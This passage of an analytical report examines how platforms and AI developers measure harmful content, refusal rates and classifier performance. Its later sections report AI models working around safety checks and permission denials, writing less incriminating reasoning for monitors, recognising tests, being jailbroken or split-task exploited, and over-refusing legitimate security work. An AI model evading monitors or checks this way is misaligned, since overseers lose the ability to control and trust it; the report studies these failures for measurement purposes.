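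Outsiders cannot search private chats in this way, so an AI company would have to do most of the work itself. With suitable privacy protections, it could have people read a random sample of conversations to find violations, then check how many of those its software had already flagged. This is expensive when violations are rare. If 5 in every 10,000 conversations break the rules, a sample of 100,000 will contain only about 50 violations. If the software had flagged 3 of those, the best estimate would be that it catches 6 percent, but the true figure could plausibly be from 2 to 16 percent.

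Planted tests are cheaper. Staff who do not run the classifiers could open ordinary accounts and hold, say, 200 conversations asking for help with a romance scam. If the company's systems flag 120 of these, they have caught 60 percent. This figure will probably be too high, because real fraudsters have more time and motivation to find wording that the classifiers miss. The company can check it against cases reported by police, victims or other companies, by looking up whether it had already flagged the accounts. These cases are also biased, since they include only misuse that somebody noticed.

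A bulk attack can distort this measure too. Suppose software catches 50 of 1,000 varied violations. If an attack adds 10,000 identical violations and the software catches them all, the share caught rises from 5 to 91 percent. The company should therefore report each type of harm separately and count an automated attack as one case. It should also publish the precision of its flags at the same threshold, because a classifier that flagged every conversation would catch every violation.

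## Estimating how often harmful content gets through

A company can estimate the prevalence of harmful content that its moderation misses by having people check a random sample of what users saw. The sample can include violations that neither software nor users noticed. But violations are rare, so the estimate may depend on a few dozen examples in a very large sample.

### How Meta estimates prevalence

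To estimate prevalence, Facebook samples views instead of posts, so a post that a million people saw is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post that one person saw. Facebook compared the metric to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. A view of a violating post counts whether Facebook found the post too late, was still reviewing it, had wrongly decided to leave it up, or never found it. Prevalence combines these failures, so readers cannot tell from a rise alone which one got worse.

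According to Facebook's *Understanding the Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2018), seeing a post counts as one view however many photographs it contains, but if the person enlarges a photograph, Facebook records another view for that photograph. Staff who label a sampled view check the whole post even if the person saw only part of it, so a view can count as violating because of a photograph the person never saw.

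Facebook uses stratified sampling, in which it samples some views more heavily than others. For example, if violations were more common in Groups than in the News Feed, it would sample a larger share of the views in Groups. It then has to weight each part of the sample by that part's share of all views, or the extra views from Groups would inflate the estimate.

In November 2020, Kantor announced Facebook's first estimate of the prevalence of hate speech. The company had sent samples to reviewers in different languages and regions, and estimated that 0.10 to 0.11 percent of views in the third quarter were of hate speech.

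### How many views to check

For a simple random sample, the margin of error at the usual 95 percent confidence level is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here, p is the share of views that violate the rules and n is the number of views in the sample. Rosen put hate speech at about 0.05 percent of views in 2021, so p is 0.0005. In a sample of 100,000 views, the margin would be 0.014 percentage points, so the company could say only that prevalence was between about 0.036 and 0.064 percent. If the next quarter's sample gave 0.04 percent, the drop could easily be due to chance.

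Halving the margin of error requires labeling four times as many views. A margin of 0.005 percentage points would require about 770,000 views. If each label took a minute, that would be 12,800 hours of work, or about seven full-time reviewers for a year.

Some violations are much rarer than hate speech. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2020), written by Facebook employees, describes how the company measured violations that occurred in as few as 1 in 100,000 items. It measured the share of items, not views, that still broke the rules after software had removed the obvious cases. Facebook could label only about 1,000 items a day for each policy area. At that rate, a simple random sample would find one of the rarest violations about every three months.

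Reporting zero for the months in between would be misleading. Even if reviewers found nothing in 30,000 randomly chosen items, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 10,000. Facebook therefore reported an upper bound that the true rate has only a 2.5 percent chance of exceeding. To tighten the bound, Torabi and colleagues grouped items by their classifier scores and combined labels from up to 30 days. A longer period would have provided more labels but could have hidden a sudden rise.

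Reporting an upper bound is safer than reporting zero, but upper bounds are hard to compare over time. When reviewers find almost nothing, the bound depends mostly on how many items they checked, so it would fall if the company doubled its sample, even if users were no safer.

### Checking what the software did not flag

An AI company can use its classifiers to sample conversations more efficiently. Suppose a classifier flags 1 percent of conversations. Reviewers read 5,000 of the flagged conversations and find that 200, or 4 percent, break the rules. They also read 20,000 unflagged conversations and find one violation.

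| Group | Share of traffic | Violations in the sample | Contribution to prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1% | 200 in 5,000 | 0.040% |
| Unflagged | 99% | 1 in 20,000 | 0.005% |
| All conversations | 100% | | 0.045% |

The reviewers found 201 violations, but the single unflagged one accounts for about a ninth of the estimate. Two more like it would have raised the estimate to about 0.055 percent. Chance alone could easily produce that difference, so the true prevalence could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.07 percent.

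A company could save most of the work by reading only flagged conversations and reporting 0.040 percent. The loss of accuracy might be small at first, but this figure would stay the same if users discovered a wording that the classifier missed and unflagged violations rose tenfold. The figure would also fall if the company made the classifier less sensitive, even if users' behavior didn't change. If the company raised the threshold so that the classifier flagged only 0.5 percent of conversations, and 6 percent of those broke the rules, the reported figure would drop to 0.030 percent.

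Reading mostly flagged conversations would also be a poor use of the reviewers' time. Given the rates in the table, reviewers who can read 25,000 conversations will estimate the total most precisely if nearly four-fifths of those conversations are unflagged, even though they will find almost no harmful content in them.

### YouTube's and Snap's violative view rates

YouTube calls its version of prevalence the violative view rate, and began tracking it internally in 2017. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* put it at 0.16 to 0.18 percent for the last quarter of 2020, down by more than 70 percent from the same quarter of 2017. So the rate in late 2017 must have been nearly 0.6 percent or higher, though at that time YouTube sampled only the last 28 days of each quarter.

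Google paid Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to assess the method. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) describes a daily sample of about 4,000 views. YouTube uses classifier scores to divide views into four risk levels, with a fifth group for videos without a score. Trained reviewers judge the sampled videos. Each day, YouTube adjusts how many views it samples from each group based on the violation rates of the previous 90 days. Barnett suggested considering 30 days instead, because a 90-day average may be out of date when rates change quickly.

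He illustrated the method with invented traffic in which 0.2 percent of views broke the rules. The lowest-risk group made up 80 percent of views and about half of the sample, while the highest-risk group made up 1 percent of views and 6 percent of the sample. A simple random sample would need about 70 percent more views to be as precise. Splitting the scored videos into eight groups instead of four reduced the error by only another 4 percent.

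Barnett found the method statistically sound. His table gives YouTube's rate for the first quarter of 2021 as 0.18 percent, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points. His conclusion mistakenly gives the rate as about 0.01 percent, one-eighteenth of the figure in the table.

Snap, the company behind Snapchat, also publishes a violative view rate, but its definition appears to differ. Snap's *Transparency Report Glossary* describes the violating content as content "that was either reported or proactively enforced on". If this means that Snap counts only views of content it already knew about, the rate leaves out everything Snap's users and software missed, and would fall if detection got worse.

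For the second half of 2025, Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives a rate of about 0.01 percent. The rates for individual policies add up to 0.014 percent, which rounds to the same figure. The rate for what Snap considers severe harms is 0.0003 percent, but the rate for child sexual exploitation and abuse alone is 0.00105 percent, more than three times as high. Either Snap calculated the two figures differently or it excludes much of that content from its severe category.

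| | Facebook | YouTube | Snapchat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 0.07–0.08% for nudity and 0.20–0.21% for violent and graphic content (Q2 2026) | 0.18% for all rules except spam (Q1 2021) | About 0.01% for all rules (second half of 2025) |
| What counts as a view | A post appears on the screen | Someone watches a video for any length of time | Someone views a Snap or a Story |
| What the rate leaves out | Comments, search results and less prominent areas (as of 2018) | Spam and livestreams, unless the livestream later becomes an ordinary video | Apparently, violations that nobody reported or detected |

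Readers cannot use these rates to rank the three services. A person scrolling through Facebook may view dozens of posts in the time it takes to watch one YouTube video. Harmless posts that the person barely notices add to the total views and lower the rate. The companies also have different rules, and a stricter company will find more violations in the same material.

### What outsiders could not check

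Facebook published a range for its hate speech estimate but not how many views it sampled to produce it. The first range, 0.10 to 0.11 percent, implies a simple random sample of about 1.6 million views, or 400,000 if the range was twice as wide before rounding. The 1,000 labels a day that Torabi and colleagues mention would total only about 90,000 in a quarter. Facebook may have labelled many more views for hate speech, or its stratified sampling may have been very efficient, but outsiders could not tell which.

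They also could not check how accurate the labellers were, which can matter more than the size of the sample. Suppose that 0.05 percent of views break the rules. If labellers miss one violation in ten, the estimate falls only slightly, to 0.045 percent. But if they also wrongly label 1 in 2,000 harmless views as violating, the estimate rises to about 0.095 percent, nearly double the true figure. A larger sample would not correct this error and would make the wrong estimate look more precise.

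In 2018, Facebook said it audited its labels and adjusted its estimates for mistakes, and that the adjustment was smaller than the published range. Later figures give reason to doubt this. The measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 0.09–0.11 percent in the fourth. Meta attributed this apparent increase to better reviewer training and changes to the review process. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) had given a similar explanation for a rise in violent content on Facebook. If better training can raise an estimate by about half, the earlier labellers were probably missing many violations, and the published ranges did not reflect this. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs* state that YouTube's confidence intervals also ignore the quality of the reviewers' work.

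Meta's use of AI to measure prevalence adds another difficulty. Meta says large language models closed gaps in enforcement and so reduced nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11 percent of views at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08 percent in mid-2026. But by then Meta was also using AI tools to measure prevalence. If similar models do both jobs, they may miss the same content. A nude picture missed in enforcement could also be labeled harmless in the sample, so the estimate would fall even though users saw just as much nudity. Meta could test for this by having people relabel part of the sample without seeing the model's labels.

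A worldwide average can also hide serious problems in one language. If a language accounts for 1 percent of views and 2 percent of those views show hate speech, that hate speech adds only 0.02 percentage points to the global figure. Outside experts who reviewed Facebook's metrics asked for prevalence by region, according to *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (Plumb, 2019). Omitting comments matters too, because a harmless post may attract abusive replies.

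Media Matters, a US media watchdog, objected that nobody could independently verify the 0.05 percent figure. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) records that auditors examined the metrics for the last quarter of 2021. Readers still lacked the data to repeat the calculation.

Outsiders can sample public posts, but they may not measure the same thing as platforms do. Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) estimates that misinformation made up about 15 percent of sampled posts on Facebook and about 25 percent on TikTok, weighted by exposure. When the fact-checking group added abusive posts and posts that supported a false narrative without stating a falsehood, the shares rose to 34 and 43 percent. These figures are hundreds of times higher than Meta's figures for rule-breaking content, but they do not contradict Meta's because much misinformation breaks no platform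 rule. Meta (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee in May that it could not provide prevalence figures for misinformation in the way it does for breaches of its rules.

### Billions of views from a small percentage

The day after Facebook published its first hate speech estimate, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US group that campaigns against antisemitism and other forms of hate, converted it into a number of views. The ADL's *Facebook’s Transparency Reporting Continues to Obscure the Scope and Impact* (2020) assumed a regular user sees 5,000 pieces of content a week. At Facebook's estimated rate of 0.10 to 0.11 percent, about 5 of those would contain hate speech. Multiplying by Facebook's 1.82 billion daily users gave as many as 10 billion views of hate speech a week, or 520 billion a year.

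The calculation is sound if the 5,000 figure is correct, but Facebook had not replied when the ADL asked it to confirm that number. If the real number was 500, the weekly total would be about 1 billion. Facebook could have resolved the uncertainty by publishing its total number of views.

Facebook told Fortune that prevalence gave a broad picture of hate speech on the service and that people should not use it to make assumptions about the average user's experience (Abril, 2020, *Facebook’s latest efforts to combat hate speech aren’t enough, ADL says*). This is a fair objection to the figure of 5 views per person. If 1 percent of users saw all of the hate speech, each of them would see about 500 examples a week. The ADL had itself argued that the average understated exposure among people who already sought out hateful material.

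The objection does not affect the total, however. Facebook's own guide had warned two years earlier that a small prevalence could still mean a large impact, because people view so much content. The total can also easily mislead in the other direction. Abril's article describes the 520 billion views as posts, but a single post with a million views would count a million times.

Neither the rate nor the total shows how exposure is distributed across users. To measure that, a company would have to sample users and estimate how many saw no violations in a week, how many saw one, and how many saw dozens. Surveys of users' own experiences have produced higher figures than prevalence estimates.

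### OpenAI's estimates for sensitive conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how often ChatGPT's users show signs of serious distress. It gives each estimate as a share of weekly active users and as a share of messages.

| Sign | Weekly users | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
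| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The rows overlap because one person can show several of these signs, so adding the rows up would count some people more than once.

As with Facebook's hate speech rate, others soon converted the percentages into numbers of people. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gave weekly figures of 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning or intent. These figures imply 800 million weekly users. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the number of weekly users at more than 900 million. If the October rate for suicidal planning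 or intent still applied, at least 1.35 million people a week would show such signs.

Measuring by week also affects the result. The share over four weeks would still be 0.15 percent if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, but about 0.6 percent if they were different people each week. A company that switched from weekly to monthly users could therefore report a much higher rate without any change in how people used its product.

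OpenAI warned that its estimates might change substantially as its methods improved, because small differences in measurement have large effects when events are so rare. It described a trade-off between precision, the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe, and recall, the share of unsafe conversations that its system detects. To detect a useful share, it has to accept some false alarms. It compared the problem to testing for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

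OpenAI reported signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01 percent of messages, or 100 in a million. Suppose a classifier catches 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the rest. It would flag about 1,090 messages, and only 8 percent of the flags would be correct. If the company reported the flag rate as the prevalence, its figure would be 0.11 percent, about eleven times the true rate. It can correct for this by having people label samples of flagged and unflagged messages. OpenAI did not say whether it had made this correction or how many messages people had read, and it gave no margins of error.

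Even a perfect estimate of this kind would not measure how often ChatGPT caused harm, because it would count someone in crisis who got a helpful answer the same as someone who got a dangerous one. The share of answers that were harmful would be a closer equivalent of Facebook's prevalence metric.

OpenAI reported only how much that share had changed. It estimated that answers falling short of its standards had become 65 percent less common in conversations about suicide and self-harm, about as much less common for psychosis and mania, and about 80 percent less common for emotional reliance. The number of poor answers that remain depends on the starting rate, which OpenAI did not give. In a million messages, about 500 would contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If 10 percent of the answers to these had been poor before the update, 17 or 18 would still be poor, compared with about 2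 if the starting rate had been 1 percent.

OpenAI did publish absolute scores for a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. In automated grading, 91 percent of the new model's answers met the company's standards. But OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, so the remaining 9 percent is not an estimate of how often the model fails in ordinary use.

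Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared more than 1,800 answers from different models. They found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. They agreed with one another about whether an answer was desirable 71 to 77 percent of the time. This agreement is modest, since two people choosing at random between the two options would agree half the time. Because they were judging the models' answers rather than identifying suicidal users, their agreement is little evidence of how accurate the 0.15 percent figure is.

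An average over all users can hide the rate for a vulnerable group, just as a global hate speech rate can hide the rate in one language. According to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026), OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in October 2026. Estimating separate rates for teenagers would require a separate sample of their messages. If teenagers sent 5 percent of messages, a random sample of 100,000 would contain only about 5,000 of theirs. At the overall rate of 0.05 percent, reviewers would expect to find two or three that showed signs of suicidal thoughts.

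To estimate the prevalence of harmful answers, an AI company would also have to decide how much of each conversation reviewers should read. Facebook's reviewers check the whole post, and the chatbot equivalent would be the whole conversation. An answer that looks harmless on its own may encourage a delusion that has developed over a hundred earlier messages. But reading whole conversations takes longer and intrudes further on users' privacy. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that already could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review. A prevalence sample would need its own reviewers, because a team that always turns to the most urgent flags will never get to the unflagged conversations.

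## Reporting refusal and classifier rates for an AI model

System cards rely mostly on prompts the developer has prepared, because a model with no users yet has no real conversations to sample. They also report how well classifiers perform on labelled examples and, less often, rates from live use. Each kind of figure resembles a platform metric.

| AI figure | Closest platform metric | Main difference |
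|---|---|---|
| Safe-answer or refusal rate on prepared prompts | Proactive rate | The developer chooses the prompts, whereas a platform counts real posts |
| Classifier performance on labelled examples | Enforcement precision | Meta relabels a sample of real decisions, whereas AI developers assemble a test set |
| Flag rate, or rate of harmful answers, in live traffic | Content actioned, or prevalence | The company's own model wrote the answers, and few people see them |

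A safe-answer rate, like a proactive rate, is often close to 100 percent and easy to mistake for a measure of the whole service. But it is more informative in one respect, because an unsafe answer to a test prompt lowers it if the grader recognizes the answer as unsafe.

### Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which it released in September, describes a test using clearly harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic reports the share of answers that did not help with the requested harm. This differs slightly from a refusal rate, because a model can also pass by steering the user toward something safe. A second set of requests is harmless but covers sensitive subjects.

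| | API, no system prompt | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers to harmful requests | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0% | 0.34% |

Other companies build Claude into their own software through an interface called the API. Claude.ai uses a system prompt, a set of standing instructions for the model, that includes safety instructions. With those instructions, harmful answers fell from 5.33 to 0.47 percent of the test. If a company reported only the Claude.ai figure, readers would learn little about an app built without such instructions.

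The second row matters because a model that refused everything would score 100 percent on the first. OpenAI similarly warns that some of the higher scores for GPT-6 Luna, a small model that resisted attacks well, may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests too.

The result also depends on how strict the grader is. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and its predecessor Claude Opus 5 on the API came from questions about illegal drugs. In one test, the model declined to give a dose for an injection but explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic, which grades conservatively, counted many such answers as failures because of their practical detail, even when they discouraged drug use. A grader who saw them as sensible harm reduction would have reported a higher score.

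Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers and monitoring that it applies to real users, so the safe-answer rate is probably lower than it would be in actual use. The 0 percent refusal rate also understates how often users are refused, since Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's classifiers block some harmless cybersecurity work. A programmer who runs into one of those blocks has in effect been refused, but the table does not count it.

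Single requests are also easier to handle than long conversations. On child safety, Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 99.90 percent of single harmful requests through the API, but behaved appropriately throughout only 84 percent (±6 percentage points) of longer conversations. On Claude.ai, the figure was 100 percent. In the longer tests, another Claude model plays a user who gradually steers toward something harmful, and the whole conversation counts as a failure if Fable 5.1 lapses once.

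The test sets can be small. For influence operations, Anthropic used 16 scenarios and generated 10 conversations from each. These 160 conversations provide less evidence than 160 unrelated ones would, because a model that mishandles a scenario in one conversation may well mishandle it in all ten.

### Why a test score is not a prevalence estimate

Every prompt in the Claude.ai test set was a harmful request, so the 0.47 percent rate of harmful answers does not apply to Claude's answers overall. Harmful requests are presumably rare in real use. If 1 in 1,000 real requests were harmful and Claude handled them as it did in the test, it would give about 5 harmful answers per million requests. If people with harmful aims found wording that worked 20 percent of the time, that number would rise to 200. The test does not measure how common harmful requests are or how skilled the people making them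 are.

In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI warns that the error rates on its main test "are not representative of average production traffic." Earlier models had come close to perfect scores on an older test, so the company built this one around cases those models had not handled well. OpenAI says that software grades tests of this type.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that release, illustrates how much the prompts matter. The table includes results from a test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and from a set of prompts that other AI models wrote to get around the safety training of earlier GPT models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports both results.

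| Subject | Prompts | Safe answers or refusals by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | OpenAI's test of severe risks | 94.3% |
| Biology | Requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse | 66.2% |
| Biology | Severe-risk prompts written to defeat earlier models | 10.3% |
| Sexual content | OpenAI's deliberately hard test | 94.8% |
| Sexual content | Simulated ChatGPT traffic | 99.93% |

The last two rows imply failure rates of 5.2 percent and 0.07 percent, a difference of more than seventyfold. Most of this difference probably comes from the denominator, since the hard test consists of difficult conversations about sex, while the simulated traffic includes requests for recipes and help with spreadsheets.

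OpenAI produced the simulated figure by taking past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, removing the last answer and having GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one. Software then labelled the new answers. This method comes much closer to measuring prevalence than a prepared test does, and OpenAI can use it before release. OpenAI forecast, for example, that 8.6 in every 100,000 answers would break its harassment rules. When it also simulated GPT-5.5 this way, the simulated rates typically differed from those in that model's real traffic by a factor of 1.2.

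The simulation leaves out conversations that include images, as well as those of users who have not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Those users may include some people with something to hide. Because the simulation replaces only the last answer, it also cannot show how a conversation would have developed if the new model had written the earlier answers.

A change in a test score may not predict the direction of the change in traffic. On the hard test of sexual content, GPT-5.6 Sol gave slightly more safe answers than GPT-5.5 (94.8 percent against 94.4). In the simulation, however, disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of answers. The difference on the hard test is small enough to be due to chance, so the simulation is the better evidence. But OpenAI accepted a 10 percent risk of a false alarm for each category it compared, so one of its apparent changes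 could easily be due to chance as well.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the model's August updates, reports a different kind of discrepancy, between simulated conversations and real use. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9 percent of messages from the updated GPT-5.6 Sol were unsafe, compared with 3.3 percent for the model it replaced. In an online experiment with real users, OpenAI saw no increase in bad answers. The simulated test may have exaggerated the problem, or the online experiment may have been too small or insensitive to detect it. OpenAI said it would investigate.

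A test and real traffic can both show an improvement, but of different sizes. In OpenAI's 2025 work on sensitive conversations, the failure rate on a hard mental health test fell from 73 to 8 percent, an 89 percent reduction, while OpenAI estimated a 65 percent reduction in real traffic. For suicide and self-harm, the reductions were much closer, at 61 percent on the test and an estimated 65 percent in traffic.

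Some apparent changes in scores reflect only a few prompts. OpenAI does not give the size of its extremism test in the July or August cards, but every score in both is a multiple of 1/53, which suggests the test contains 53 prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 96.2 percent in July would then mean 2 failures, and its 90.6 percent in August would mean 5. The August score is compatible with a true rate of about 80 to 96 percent on prompts of this kind. OpenAI also ran the August tests at the model's lowest reasoning setting, because most people use it that way, so the two scores may not be comparable.

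### Classifier scores on labelled examples

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out messages about biology or cybersecurity, and passes these to a slower model that decides whether to block the answer. OpenAI tested this system on high-risk examples from real traffic, its own investigations and synthetic conversations, which experts checked. The system caught 94.8 percent of the biology cases and 80.6 percent of the cybersecurity cases.

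These percentages estimate recall only for violations like those in the test set. OpenAI included many borderline cases, so the system may catch a larger share of blatant violations. But investigators can contribute only the misuse they have found, so the system may catch a smaller share of the misuse they missed.

Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1's classifiers scored 100 percent on the company's own test of harmful cybersecurity requests. OpenAI's classifiers scored 80.6 percent on OpenAI's test. These scores don't show which classifiers are better, because each company wrote its own test and has its own rules about what to block.

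OpenAI published its recall figures without a precision figure, so readers cannot tell how many harmless answers the system blocks. To examine how its classifiers treat harmless conversations, Anthropic took cybersecurity conversations from the traffic of two older models and had a language model select the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these than Claude Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's. Because users wrote these conversations, the comparison is closer to enforcement precision than a test on invented examples would be, though it still depends on the language model's judgement of what counts as defensive.

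The failure rates of two safeguards can't be combined without knowing how often both fail on the same requests. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 5.7 percent of OpenAI's severe biology prompts, and the monitoring system missed 5.2 percent of the biology cases in a different test set. About 0.3 percent of harmful requests would get past both safeguards if their failures were unrelated, but the figure could be as high as 5.2 percent if they failed on the same requests. OpenAI trains the model and the classifiers separately to make shared failures less likely, but these two scores don't measure how well this works.

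A fixed test set also doesn't adapt to the safeguards the way an attacker would. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in several rounds. In every round, often within hours, it found universal jailbreaks, which are ways around the safeguards that work for many different requests. OpenAI worked to fix the ones it was told about, but the institute expected to find more.

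Attackers can also split a harmful task into parts that are individually allowed. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, reported 11 possible failures. In 10 of them, its testers had split an attack into requests that Anthropic's policy permits, such as explaining a type of vulnerability. Four of those 10 sessions ended in a working exploit, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. A classifier that allowed every request in the 10 sessions would have a perfect score if each request were judged separately.

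### What a falling flag rate can mean

Suppose a classifier flags 0.8 percent of conversations in one quarter and 0.6 percent in the next. The table shows four ways this could happen in a million conversations.

| | Harmful | Harmful and flagged | Harmless but flagged | All flagged | Harmful and missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 5,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| Less misuse | 2,500 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 500 |
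| Fewer false alarms | 5,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Higher threshold | 5,000 | 3,500 | 2,500 | 6,000 | 1,500 |
| Users learn to evade it | 5,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 |

The flag rate is the same in the last four rows, but the number of missed harmful conversations ranges from 500 to 3,000. Finding that number requires sampling unflagged conversations. The flag rate would also fall if harmless use grew faster than misuse.

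Developers often change their safeguards between models, so someone who saw only the number of blocks could mistake a change in safeguards for a change in misuse. Fable 5.1's classifiers allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's blocked, so the same traffic should now produce fewer blocks. In July, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and attributed this to a more cautious approach that could inconvenience legitimate users.

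Misses are a particular concern when software monitors the behavior of the model itself. OpenAI simulated using GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks. Astra received about 53 percent fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misbehavior. The monitor judged each case by reading the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely to put incriminating information there. The decline could mean Astra misbehaved less, left less evidence, or both.

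Other tests support the first explanation. After a safety check denied permission for an action, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the denial in 5 percent of trials, while Astra never did. These tests measured the models' actions, so the results depend less on what the models wrote about their intentions. But the tests covered a narrow range of situations, and OpenAI cautions that zero failures in a test do not establish reliability elsewhere.

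Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. In fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions, it caught the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, or starting other agents with those checks turned off. This rate, too, counts only detected cases. Anthropic also found the model unusually good at completing hidden side tasks unnoticed when told to, and took this as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

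### Rerunning the tests from outside

Outsiders can test a public AI model by sending it prompts and reading the answers, whereas they cannot repeat Facebook's prevalence estimate. They can give the same 1,000 prompts to models from several companies, use one grader for all of them, and repeat the test whenever a new model comes out. This kind of testing is the main advantage that AI safety indicators have over platform metrics, which reflect different rules, users and ways of counting. If a model answers 95 percent of the 1,000 prompts safely, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points.

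SecureBio and OpenAI both tested two OpenAI models on harmful and harmless biology requests. SecureBio's results show what an independent test can add, although SecureBio had special access to a version with safeguards.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severe-risk requests handled safely, OpenAI's test | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Harmful requests refused, SecureBio's test | 66.2% | 82.9% |
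| Harmless requests allowed, OpenAI's test | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| Harmless requests allowed, SecureBio's test | 99% | 95.3% |

The tests all show that Astra is more cautious and that this disadvantages legitimate users, but their results differ on how much harmful material still gets through. In OpenAI's test, Astra fails on 1 severe request in 500, while in SecureBio's it fails to refuse about 1 harmful request in 6. The two organizations chose different requests and may have drawn the line in different places, so neither number is wrong. SecureBio also notes that the answers it doesn't count as refusals vary in how risky they are. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's result would not know how much the failure rate depends on who wrote the test.

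An outside tester should send each prompt more than once, since a model can answer the same request differently each time. If a harmful request succeeds 5 percent of the time, a single test will usually miss the problem, but someone who makes 15 independent attempts has a 54 percent chance of getting the answer at least once. The security company Gray Swan reports success rates over repeated attempts for attacks hidden in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page. Within 15 attempts, the estimated success rate was 27.0 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 percent against Astra.

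### Obstacles to a fair outside test

The first obstacle is that developers keep most of their test prompts private. They have a good reason, because a model trained on published prompts could score well without becoming safer. But outsiders, who can run a similar test, cannot check the 99.53 percent figure. Anthropic has, however, released its test of political even-handedness and some of its election tests for others to use.

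Models also change while keeping the same name. Since August, the name GPT-5.6 Sol has referred to one version in ChatGPT and an older one in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous default in ChatGPT, scored 82.9 percent on OpenAI's hard test of sexual content involving minors, then 99.1 percent after an update in May and 93.9 percent after another in June. OpenAI disclosed these versions and their scores. If a company didn't disclose an update, outsiders who repeated a test might attribute a different result to chance or to their own error. Testers should record the date, product, reasoning setting and any system prompt, as well as the model's name.

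Safeguards can also vary by user. OpenAI's Daybreak program gives approved security professionals wider access. Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit (a demonstration that a security flaw can be used in an attack) with ordinary access, and 92 percent with the program's Daybreak Blue access. OpenAI also applies a stricter version of Astra's refusal training to accounts it considers high-risk.

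A tester who sends hundreds of harmful prompts from one account looks like an attacker. If the company tightens the safeguards on that account partway through, the tester will measure a higher refusal rate than an ordinary user would encounter on a first attempt. Spreading the prompts over many accounts would avoid this, but companies ban people for similar behavior. When Fable 5.1's classifiers flag a request, most of Anthropic's interfaces send it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a tester who ignored the switch would attribute Opus 4.8's answer to Fable 5.1.

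Finally, a model may recognize that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Platforms never had this problem, because a Facebook post stays the same whether or not someone samples it. OpenAI looks for cases where a model's written reasoning discusses how someone will grade or monitor it. This check can reveal only what the model writes down, and OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. Prompts taken from real conversations, like those in OpenAI's simulation, should be harder to recognize as a test, but outsiders rarely have access to real conversations.

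## Keeping figures comparable when definitions change

A company that tracks a safety indicator for years will eventually change its measurement methods. It will fix bugs, rewrite its rules and retrain its reviewers, and any of these can move the published figure even if what users see stays the same. Meta's *Getting better at measurement* acknowledges that changes to policies, processes or methods "inherently change the metrics calculations themselves."

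Meta keeps a public log of corrections to its enforcement report, with 16 entries from November 2019 to August 2024. Most of the changes fall into four categories.

| Kind of change | Example | Earlier figures |
|---|---|---|
| Counting rules | A logging fault miscounted removals (found in 2019) | Corrected for three quarters |
| Category moves | Cruel and insensitive content left the hate speech category (2020) | Recalculated for three quarters |
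| | Phishing left the spam category (2023) | No revision listed |
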